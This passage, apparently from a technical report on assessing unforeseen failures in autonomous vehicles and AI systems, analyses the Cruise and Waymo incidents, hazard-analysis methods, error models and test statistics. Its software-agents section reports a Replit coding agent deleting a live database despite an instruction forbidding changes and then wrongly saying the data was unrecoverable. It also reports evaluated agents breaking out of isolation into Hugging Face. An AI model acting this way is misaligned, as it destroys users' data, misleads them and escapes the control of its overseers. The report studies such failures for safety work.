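Uber's management of the risk explains more of the outcome than emergence does. The company expected its experimental system to make mistakes and relied on the operator to catch them. The operator was streaming a television show and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber rarely checked what its operators were doing and had removed the second operator from its cars.

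### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, owned by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked, hit her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the collision and found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis with parts blacked out.

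After some collisions, Cruise's cars made an emergency stop and stayed put, and after others they pulled over out of traffic. The collision detector used the tracker's latest information about nearby objects to work out where an impact had occurred. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the taxi that its laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The tracker's estimate of her position was therefore wrong, and the collision detector registered an impact on the side of the taxi.

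The rules called for the taxi to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already there, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and kept driving. The taxi began its final stop only after the pedestrian's body had held back a wheel and the car registered the mismatch between its wheels as a fault. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

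The taxi used a learned model to predict how nearby people and vehicles would move. Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, the model's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, not whether they might hit each other and one of them might end up in front of the taxi.

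Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) makes the strongest case for a plain component fault, placing the defect in the collision detection subsystem. Cruise fixed it by updating only that subsystem, and stated that an updated car would have stayed where it was. On this view, engineers could have found the problem by testing how the detector responded to a person lying low in front of the car.

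To work, such a test would have needed the tracker's real output for a person hidden from the car's scanners by its own body. Given the person's true position instead, the detector might well have registered a frontal impact. The failure therefore looks like a component fault if the subsystem includes the tracker, and like an interaction if it doesn't. A successful repair in one place doesn't prove that the whole cause was there. A correct map might also have kept the taxi still, and Exponent lists the map error as a contributing factor.

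Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, thinks the case shows why engineers must look for functional insufficiencies as well as faults in the narrower sense. Map errors are inevitable, so he thinks the taxi should have been able to cope with one. It also had a recent record of a pedestrian who had probably been hit and had then disappeared from its tracking. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed approval from remote staff before it moved again. Staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was pulling over. A rule against moving after a collision until someone has checked would have guarded against both the wrong impact location and the wrong map.

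Before the collision, this behaviour was probably near the upper bound. Cruise had certainly considered hitting pedestrians, because its collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a vulnerable person. But nobody seems to have foreseen that the car could drag someone along while pulling over. Some of Cruise's staff later called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. That is consistent with a lack of foresight, although they were talking about the tracking and not the decision to pull over. Much of the technical analysis is redacted, so outsiders can't check what Cruise's engineers had written down beforehand.

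After the collision, Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations. It estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise could not get this estimate from the collision detector's specification, and even with whole-system simulations the range was tenfold. At those rates, a fleet that had driven 5 million miles, roughly Cruise's total at the time, would have had a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision.

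### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and stayed there. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to go. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and then waits for their reply.

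According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day during a power outage, but the outage caused a spike in the cars' requests for confirmation. The backlog delayed some replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

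Long waits develop if requests arrive even slightly faster than staff can answer them. In an invented example, ten staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. They can keep up with 18 requests a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to answer, even though each car and each member of staff is working as well as before. A test with one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem, because it arises only when many cars ask for help at about the same time, as they do in a power cut.

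Waymo (2026) later told California's regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of those stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. But the total also includes stops for congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour and ordinary traffic. Waymo did not say how many came from waiting for a confirmation, so the total can't be used to measure the effect of the backlog.

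The timing supports Waymo's explanation. Some lights had failed by noon, but the company reports no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 p.m.

The city's records suggest that the backlog caused only part of the disruption. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. At about 2.20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests, firefighters on their way to the substation that had caused the outage found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Another stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency accepts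 that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Some of the cars also got in each other's way. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam. This is difficult if the company's software and remote staff handle each car separately.

A second queue formed on the telephone line that Waymo provides for emergency services. The city's dispatchers made 31 calls to it, totalling over two and a half hours, and SFMTA believes they spent most of that time on hold. Earlier, in June 2025, five calls to the line took 38 minutes and did not produce an effective response.

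Waymo and the city disagree about whether the failure was foreseeable. Waymo called the combination of circumstances a novel challenge, whereas the city argues that everyone knows widespread power cuts will happen. According to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, city officials had recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly before Waymo won approval for its commercial service in August 2023. Emergency crews had also warned of delays. These warnings were too general for an engineer to conclude from them that the confirmation system should be tested with hundreds of cars at once. The trouble in June was a more specific warning, but it concerned the telephone line, not the confirmation system.

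Waymo could still have predicted the backlog with a short calculation if it knew how often a car asks for help at a dark signal, how long staff take to reply, and how many cars and staff would be on duty. In that case, the backlog was an overlooked behaviour. If Waymo had never measured how often cars ask for help in a large outage, the backlog was emergent relative to what it knew. Waymo has not published the figures needed to determine which was the case.

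Fortune (2025) reported Koopman's view that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. His view seems to explain most of what is known. Waymo had expanded its fleet while keeping a confirmation procedure from its early days, and the company says it is adapting the procedure to its current scale. It has since set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. The behaviour is therefore now at or near the lower bound. Waymo knows that a large outage can overload its staff, but how long the delays last next time will depend on the traffic and on how many cars are out.

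### Software agents

A software agent can also cause harm through conventional tools that work correctly. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database. The agent was a language model connected to tools that could write programs and run database commands. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it ran commands that wiped records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

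The database worked as designed, carrying out valid commands from a program that had permission to give them. The language model did not follow a clear instruction, which is a component fault. But the damage also depended on how Replit had connected the two. Lemkin's instruction existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing between the model and the database enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, which changes the connection but not the model.

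The possibility of such a loss was not emergent, because it followed from two facts engineers already knew: language models sometimes disregard instructions, and databases execute valid commands. Engineers could not calculate how often it would happen in long sessions with real users, so the rate was at the lower bound both before and after the incident. Lemkin's numbers describe the damage in one case and do not measure that rate. The agent's explanations are poor evidence of the cause, since it also stated that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin then restored it.

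Testing agents one at a time may also miss what many agents do together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

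## Assessing behaviour that is known but hard to predict

The delivery vehicle's team knows about the missed stops but still has to find out which circumstances cause them and how often they will happen on the road.

Some methods help engineers work out how a known hazard could arise. Others combine the subsystems in a model or a test to give a failure rate, or a proof that holds under stated conditions. All of them rely on somebody having thought of the relevant cause, but at different points, and an assessor needs to know where each method does so.

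### Tracing a hazard through the control loop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the delivery vehicle, one loss is an injury to someone in the street. One hazard is that the vehicle is moving towards a pedestrian and is too close to stop. Another is that it brakes hard for no reason with a cyclist close behind. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that analysts can turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. The second hazard, for example, becomes the constraint that the vehicle must not brake hard when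 its path is clear.

Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of which parts give commands and what information they get back. The vehicle's planner sends commands to the brake, the brake changes the vehicle's speed, and the camera, detector and tracker send back information about people nearby. The tracks are the planner's "process model", its stored account of the situation it controls. A fuller diagram would include the staff who choose the vehicle's routes and the supplier who updates its detector.

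In the third step, the analysts consider how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing, do harm when given, come at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time. Finally, they look for scenarios that would cause each unsafe command. For the planner's order to make an emergency stop, the last two steps might produce this:

| Problem with the order | Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
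|---|---|---|
| Missing | The planner gives no order with a pedestrian ahead | The detector's misses keep resetting the tracker's count |
| Harmful | The planner orders a stop on a clear road with a cyclist behind | A tilted camera makes the tracker place a bystander too close |
| Late | The planner orders a stop less than 12 metres from a pedestrian | The detector is slow in a crowd and leaves the tracker too little computing time |
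| Ends too soon | The planner cancels the order before the vehicle stops | The vehicle's nose dips, so the tracker places the pedestrian too far away |

In each row, the planner has wrong or outdated information about the street. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives a similar example from spaceflight. A lander's legs vibrate as they unfold, producing a false touchdown signal. The computer then registers a landing and switches off the thrusters in mid-air.

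None of the causes in the table requires a broken part. This is the main difference from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an established method in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects up to the whole system. Engineers using FMEA would record that the brake might lose pressure or the detector might miss someone, but they would have no obvious place to record a planner that cancels its own stop when the nose dips, because the planner, tracker and brake all work as specified. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) likewise presents STPA as a way to find unsafe interactions between components that function correctly.

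STPA's measured advantage over FMEA is modest. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes. The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21. Eleven of the STPA hazards matched 13 of the FMEA hazards, because two STPA descriptions each covered two FMEA entries. Of the 30 distinct hazards, 11 were found only by the STPA analyst and 8 only by the FMEA analyst.

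Sulaman and colleagues classified about two of the 11 STPA-only hazards as interactions between components, and none of the FMEA-only ones. The STPA analyst also gave more detailed causes, such as delayed messages. But only the FMEA analyst listed failures to switch between automatic and manual braking, scoring their risk at 80 out of a possible 125. With one analyst per method, the differences may reflect the people as much as the methods, since the FMEA analyst had 20 years' experience in industry and the STPA analyst had about five years in safety research. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods gave similar results. An assessor could reasonably ask for both. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) also discusses combining methods to analyse automatic emergency brakes.

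Leveson makes a stronger claim for STPA, saying that controlled studies show it finds more causal scenarios, which she calls "unknown unknowns". The speed bump example is a reason for some caution, because before the crash an analyst could have asked why the tracker might place a bystander in the road, written "detector error" and moved on. STPA assumes that the control diagram shows every way one part can affect another, and this vehicle's diagram would probably have left out the suspension. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. That should help reviewers notice if nobody has considered late orders, but it may not help them notice that an analysis of late orders has missed a cause.

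Analysts also have to adapt the method when the controller is learned. The delivery vehicle's planner follows rules that people can read. When a neural network has learned the control policy instead, *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that the method's steps need reinterpreting. *UniSTPA* (2025) extends STPA to driving systems trained end to end, because earlier studies had mostly covered separate modules.

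### Failures between people and AI systems

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a five-step method for finding failures between people and AI systems while engineers are still designing them:

1. Draw a diagram of what the person and the AI system each do, with a separate lane for each.
2. Mark every point where information passes from one lane to the other.
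3. Apply a general list of failure types to each of those points.
4. Restate the relevant failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace the causes of each failure backwards through the diagram and its effects forwards.

The general list comes from two sets of questions. One set concerns whether people use the system's output as its designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The other concerns the output itself, including how accurate it is, whether its errors follow a pattern, and how much it changes when the input changes slightly.

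Their command-and-control example is an imaginary AI system that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. When an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, the system recommends a place for it in the sequence. In step 4, the general failure "output is unstable" becomes "the recommended sequence keeps changing", and another becomes a recommendation that the controller cannot understand. Tracing the second failure forwards, Larwood and colleagues find that the controller might start to ignore the system, or might follow its advice without understanding it. Tests of the AI system alone would not show either reaction.

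Larwood and colleagues concentrate on steps 2 to 4 and offer no fixed procedure for the tracing. They don't compare their results with those of another method, so it is hard to say how much theirs adds. The method assumes that the diagram includes the interaction that matters and that the list includes the right type of failure. It also examines interactions one at a time, so Waymo's engineers could have drawn one car sending a confirmation request to one member of staff, worked through the whole list, and still not have thought of hundreds of cars sending requests at once.

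### Causal models

Engineers still need evidence that the scenarios they have listed can happen. Simon Burton, co-author of *Closing the gaps*, has proposed basing safety arguments for machine learning on causal models, which connect a learned subsystem's weaknesses to their origins and to the hazards they can cause. For the delivery vehicle, one chain might start with too few training pictures of large parcels. The detector therefore misses people carrying such parcels, the tracker never completes its count, and the vehicle doesn't stop.

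The team can look for evidence of each link separately. It can count the parcels in the training pictures, measure the detector's misses on film of people carrying parcels, and feed those detections to the tracker. It can also test the explanation by adding pictures of parcels to the training set. If the misses continue, the real cause may be something that often accompanies parcels, such as a parked van that hides people's legs.

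But if a cause is missing from the model, nobody collects evidence for it, and the argument can look complete without it. Even a perfect explanation of why the detector misses people would not have predicted the stop at the speed bump, because the detector had not missed anyone.

### Replacing the learned subsystem with an error model

To estimate how often a scenario happens, engineers can simulate the closed loop. Realistic pictures take a lot of computing to produce, and a detector may respond to them differently from real ones. Engineers can instead leave out the camera and the detector and give the rest of the vehicle the true scene with errors added, much as Piazzoni and colleagues did with Apollo. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes such a perception error model as:

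> PEM(W) = W + ε

Here W is the vehicle's true surroundings and ε is the error. The model covers sudden jumps, random noise and a steady bias within known limits. In the delivery vehicle, these might be a pedestrian who disappears for several pictures, a box that jitters by a few centimetres, and a tracker that places everyone slightly too close. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites an argument that photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the model captures the errors' main characteristics and probabilities.

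One of those characteristics is how the errors cluster. Let *r* again be the probability that one miss follows another, and keep the delivery vehicle's average miss rate at 1%. If *r* is 0.8, the vehicle fails to register about one pedestrian in 8,400 in the 25 pictures before the 15-metre mark. The failure rate rises to about one in 820 if *r* is 0.9, and about one in 280 if *r* is 0.95. The team therefore has to measure *r* from continuous recordings and report how the failure rate changes across the plausible values.

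An error model contains only the errors that someone measured or chose to add. If the team made all its recordings on a flat track, the model has no errors from a tilted camera, and a million simulated trips over speed bumps would not produce the false stop.

### An error model for taxiing aircraft

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses an error model to study an experimental Boeing system that steers an aeroplane along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate how far the plane is from the line and which way it is pointing. A conventional controller then steers the plane left, right or straight ahead. The system fails if the plane strays more than 8 metres from the line or points more than 35 degrees away from it.

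The researchers replaced the camera and the network with tables of probabilities. They divided the plane's position into five bands and its heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures, and counted how often it reported each band. These were the results for heading:

| True heading | Pictures | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
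| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

With these tables, the whole system becomes a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure.

A reader can follow one such path by hand using the published tables and control rules. The plane starts on the line, pointing straight. In 26.6% of cases, wrong estimates make the controller turn right, usually because TaxiNet has wrongly estimated that the plane is pointing left. The plane is now to the right of the line and pointing right, so it should turn back. But in 3.7% of those cases, further errors make the controller turn right again, which takes the plane past the permitted angle. The probability of failing this way in the first two decisions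 is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%, which can't be calculated from TaxiNet's accuracy or the controller's rules alone.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks the network's internal activity for patterns associated with large errors. If a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of failures in a row. About 82% of the pictures passed, and TaxiNet reported the right heading for 76% of those, compared with 70% of all pictures. In the two-decision calculation, the guard reduces the probability of failure to about 0.4%, not counting runs it stops. The researchers' own calculations for longer runs also gave lower failure probabilities with the guard.

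The analysis assumes that the test pictures are independent and representative, and that conditions don't change over time. It also assumes that each new picture has an independent chance of passing the guard's check, although glare that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next. It assigns a probability of zero to errors that never occurred in the test pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but these did not cover unobserved changes of state. The researchers also could not compute the intervals for more than four steps within two hours.

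The choice of variables matters too. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), which also studies camera-guided taxiing, found that success depended critically on where the plane started along the runway. The tables for TaxiNet don't include that distance, so their error rates average over it.

### Separate error models for different conditions

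An average can also hide the effect of light. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided TaxiNet's pictures into bright and dark ones. The network reported the right heading in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps for a plane with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight. It was 3.0% in bright light, 55.1% in the dark and 30.7% when they pooled the pictures. The pooled model in effect picks bright or dark at random at every step, but the light on a real taxiway doesn't change that way.

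The order of conditions can also matter. Watson and colleagues also analysed a simulated race car on tracks made of four sections. Its worst-case probability of failure was 6.9% for four right turns, 33.8% for four left turns and zero, to two decimal places, for four straights. It was 51.4% for a right turn followed by two straights and a left turn, even though that track has only one left turn. This is probably because the car enters the left turn in a bad position; in other runs, it did much worse on left turns when it started on the right-hand side.

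For routes that nobody can specify in advance, Watson and colleagues proved a general limit. Suppose that, from any start within an agreed set of conditions, each section causes a failure with probability at most ε, and that a car that gets through it is still within the set. Then for *k* sections in any order:

> probability of failure ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

If ε is 1%, ten sections give at most 9.6%. This limit holds for any order of the listed sections, but it assumes that the list is complete. Somebody would have to realise that a wet taxiway mattered before adding pictures and a separate error model for it.

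### Contracts on the learned subsystem's output

Engineers can also work out which errors the rest of the system can tolerate and write them into a contract on the learned subsystem's output. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed using such contracts to verify the other subsystems separately. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues derived one automatically for the taxiing system. They let the network report anything, traced every possible failure back to the reports that led to it, and ruled those reports out. This produced the least restrictive contract that keeps the plane safe in their model.

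This contract permits some wrong answers. If the plane is to the right of the line and pointing right, for example, the network may report that it is on the line, as long as it gets the heading right. It may also report that the plane is pointing straight, if it gets the position right. The controller turns left in both cases. In the simplest version, the model of the controller and the plane has 99 states, but a contract that refers only to the network's reports needs seven. A guard could easily check that contract while the plane is moving.

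Nobody can prove that the network will satisfy the contract. Using measured error rates, Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a violation approaches 1 as the run gets longer. The guard will therefore have to intervene eventually, and the system is safe only if it has a safe response, such as stopping.

A contract also protects only against failures that somebody has defined. For example, a contract derived from the delivery vehicle's requirement to stop for every pedestrian in its path would permit the emergency stop at the speed bump, because stopping for a bystander doesn't violate that requirement.

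### Proofs that cover every generated picture

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tried to prove that a simulated car would always stop before a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a camera picture, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. A third network replaces the camera and generates a range of possible pictures for each distance.

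The researchers divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they first simulated many runs to look for a failure. If they found none, they calculated limits on everything the car could do and checked whether those limits ruled out a collision. With an existing generator of greyscale pictures, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failing run in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. The work took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. With colour pictures and a more faithful generator, they have so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. They have not yet analysed most of the remaining 1,825.

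Because the proof allows for the worst picture at every step, nobody has to measure how errors cluster. But it doesn't give a failure rate, and a failing cell may also contain safe starting points. The proof applies only to pictures from the generator, and Akinwande and colleagues have no formal guarantee that the generator matches a real camera. If the generated pictures don't show how a speed bump tilts the camera, the proof doesn't cover speed bumps.

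### Testing combinations of subsystems

Engineers can also test the real subsystems together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a larger vehicle has ten subsystems with four modes each, such as normal, slow, restarting and off. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint modes, which would take about 120 years to test at one hour each.

Pairwise testing requires far fewer tests. It covers every mode of each subsystem with every mode of each other subsystem at least once. The ten subsystems form 45 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of modes, so the team has 720 combinations to cover. Each test sets the modes of all ten subsystems and therefore covers 45 combinations at once. The team needs at least 16 tests, and a well-chosen set contains only a few dozen.

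Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three subsystems. Suppose three programs share a computer that has 100 milliseconds to process each picture:

| Program | Usual time | Time when busy |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 60 ms | 70 ms |
| Tracker | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| Data recorder | 5 ms | 15 ms |

With any two of the three busy, the total is 95 milliseconds and the computer keeps up, but with all three busy it is 105 milliseconds and the computer falls behind. A pairwise test set might never include that case. Any three subsystems with four modes each have 64 combinations of modes, so a set of 24 tests can include at most 24 of them. There are 120 groups of three subsystems, which gives 120 × 64 = 7,680 combinations, and covering them all takes at least 64 tests. That may still be practical, so an assessor should ask why a team stopped at pairs.

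This scheme is harder to apply to learned subsystems, because a detector has no switch for "misses the same person repeatedly". The team would have to add artificial errors or find pictures that cause real ones. Combination tests can also miss failures that depend on order, like the race car's failure on the track with one left turn. They cover only the modes somebody has listed. When the delivery vehicle stopped at the speed bump, every subsystem was in its normal mode, and the list did not include the shape of the road.

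## Assessing a system for behaviour nobody has foreseen

Assessors can't write a test for behaviour that nobody has thought of, but they can estimate how likely new behaviour is, and limit the harm it could do, without knowing what it will be. Estimates alone are not enough, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that design, testing or proof alone can't guarantee that a system with learned parts will behave only in ways people anticipated.

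### What a clean record shows

Suppose the delivery vehicle makes 3,000 trips on ordinary streets and observers see no dangerous failure of any kind. If every trip has the same chance *p* of such a failure, and one trip doesn't affect another, the chance of *n* trips without a failure is:

> (1 − p)ⁿ

If the vehicle failed on 1 trip in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 trips without a failure would be about 5%. The team can therefore state with 95% confidence that the vehicle fails on no more than about 1 trip in 1,000. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, because the 95% limit after *n* trips without a failure is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. A single failure in the 3,000 trips would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

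*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above the limit. The figure is easy to misread as the probability that the vehicle is safe enough.

The rule can be applied without a list of possible causes, so it is useful for unforeseen behaviour. The team later found a false-stop rate of 0.3% at speed bumps when someone was on the pavement. At that rate, 1,000 such passes before release would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one false stop, even if nobody was looking for it. Observers would still have had to recognise the stop as a failure, and an unnecessary stop on an empty road can look like caution.

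Finding rare failures takes more test trips than most teams can run. One remedy is importance sampling, in which engineers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and then scale the results down. If simulated children run into the road 1,000 times as often as real ones, each resulting collision counts as a thousandth of a collision. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses this method to estimate a vehicle's crash rate, and looks for failure modes that predefined scenarios would miss. To save trips this way, engineers must know which situations are dangerous, and a team that considered speed bumps harmless would have had no reason to simulate more of them.

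### Surprises that happen only once

Long trials usually produce some surprises, and how often each kind recurs helps to show how many remain unseen. Suppose that in 10,000 trips the vehicle stops once because a passing lorry shakes the camera, once because the tracker confuses two children who cross paths, and once because hot weather slows the computer. Every other kind of behaviour occurs at least twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trip shows a new kind is:

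> kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of trials = 3/10,000

This works because a trip taken at random out of the record has a three in 10,000 chance of showing behaviour that appears in no other trip. If the next trip is like the earlier ones, its chance of showing something new should be about the same.

Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes, and ecologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which one program feeds vast numbers of generated inputs to another. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to the decision to release software. Its trials are real users' encounters with the software, so the result estimates how many users will meet an unknown defect, whereas a fuzzer's result depends on how the fuzzer chooses its inputs.

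They show that the estimate is slightly too high on average, which is the safer direction for a release decision, but a single estimate can still be too low. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 50 encounters averaged 8.1%, compared with a true figure of 7.7%, but it fell below the true figure in 43% of runs. Chance also affects the delivery vehicle's count of three, since another 10,000 trips in the same conditions could easily produce one or five. If every observed kind had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but that would not show that the risk was zero.

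The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its records. If the team treats the shaken camera and the tilted camera as one kind of behaviour, only two kinds remain that occurred once. The team also needs a record of every occurrence, so Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas reject public bug archives, where people usually file a defect once, however many users it affects. Their estimate counts a trivial glitch and a crash equally, so 3 in 10,000 is the chance of a new behaviour, not of an injury.

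### How deployment changes the conditions

Both calculations assume that trials are independent and that the future resembles the past. Böhme compares a fuzzer's limited range of inputs to a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh. Similarly, trials on a flat track cannot reveal behaviour that occurs only on other terrain.

Some doubt about independence can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean record. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides whether a car's planned movement is safe. They calculated the lowest confidence in the monitor that an assessor's stated evidence could justify. When the assessor had some doubt about independence, this confidence first rose with the number of correct decisions and then fell towards zero. This is because even an unreliable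 monitor can build up a long clean record if easy conditions persist. The delivery vehicle might similarly complete 3,000 summer trips without meeting any wet leaves.

Conditions change further after deployment. The company moves into new districts, the seasons change and the supplier retrains the detector. Pedestrians may learn that the vehicle always stops and start stepping out in front of it. A larger fleet can also behave in ways that a small one cannot, as Waymo's backlog of requests showed.

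Old evidence can keep some of its value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven through the winter without failing and will now be driven in summer. In its example, if the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 summer ones. Additional winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. A company moving from summer to winter could hardly give its earlier evidence the same weight. The method assumes that the vehicle stays the same, so it does not yet cover a retrained detector.

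### One failure in a billion hours

A few thousand trips can support a modest claim, but some systems need a far lower failure rate. Regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that operating life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a target of about 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft meets this target would take about 10⁹ failure-free hours, which is more than a century even with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Under the rule of three, a 95% confidence limit of 10⁻⁹ would take three times as long.

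Self-driving cars may face similar targets. Human drivers in the United States have slightly more than ten fatal accidents per billion miles, or about one every four million hours at 25 miles an hour. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the target for self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times better, or one fatal accident in 400 million to four billion hours.

Aircraft makers can support their claims because they combine testing with knowledge of the design. Suppose a thorough review leaves assessors 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, and the system then runs for *n* hours without failing. Any faults that cause frequent failures would probably have shown up by then, and any that cause very rare failures probably won't show up soon. The chance of another *n* hours without failure is therefore at least 98.7%, whatever constant failure rate the faults might cause, compared with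 about 50% without the review. For another 10*n* hours it is still about 96%, which fits the tenfold credit that Bloomfield and Rushby allow. Most of this confidence comes from the review rather than the test hours.

Learned subsystems weaken the review because assessors can be confident that a design has no faults only if they understand why its parts work. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for most learned parts, and conclude that systems containing such parts may not qualify for the credit. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues more bluntly that nobody can expect automated-vehicle software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect learned models. The 95% then becomes zero, and the calculation gives no credit.

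Assessors may still be able to justify a weaker belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that if this initial confidence is fairly high, it could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level. However, it is difficult to find evidence for that confidence without an impractical amount of driving.

A single failure can also greatly increase the amount of testing needed. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who treats false alarms and missed dangers as separate kinds of failure may then need about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the same confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that combines the two kinds would suggest.

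### Guards

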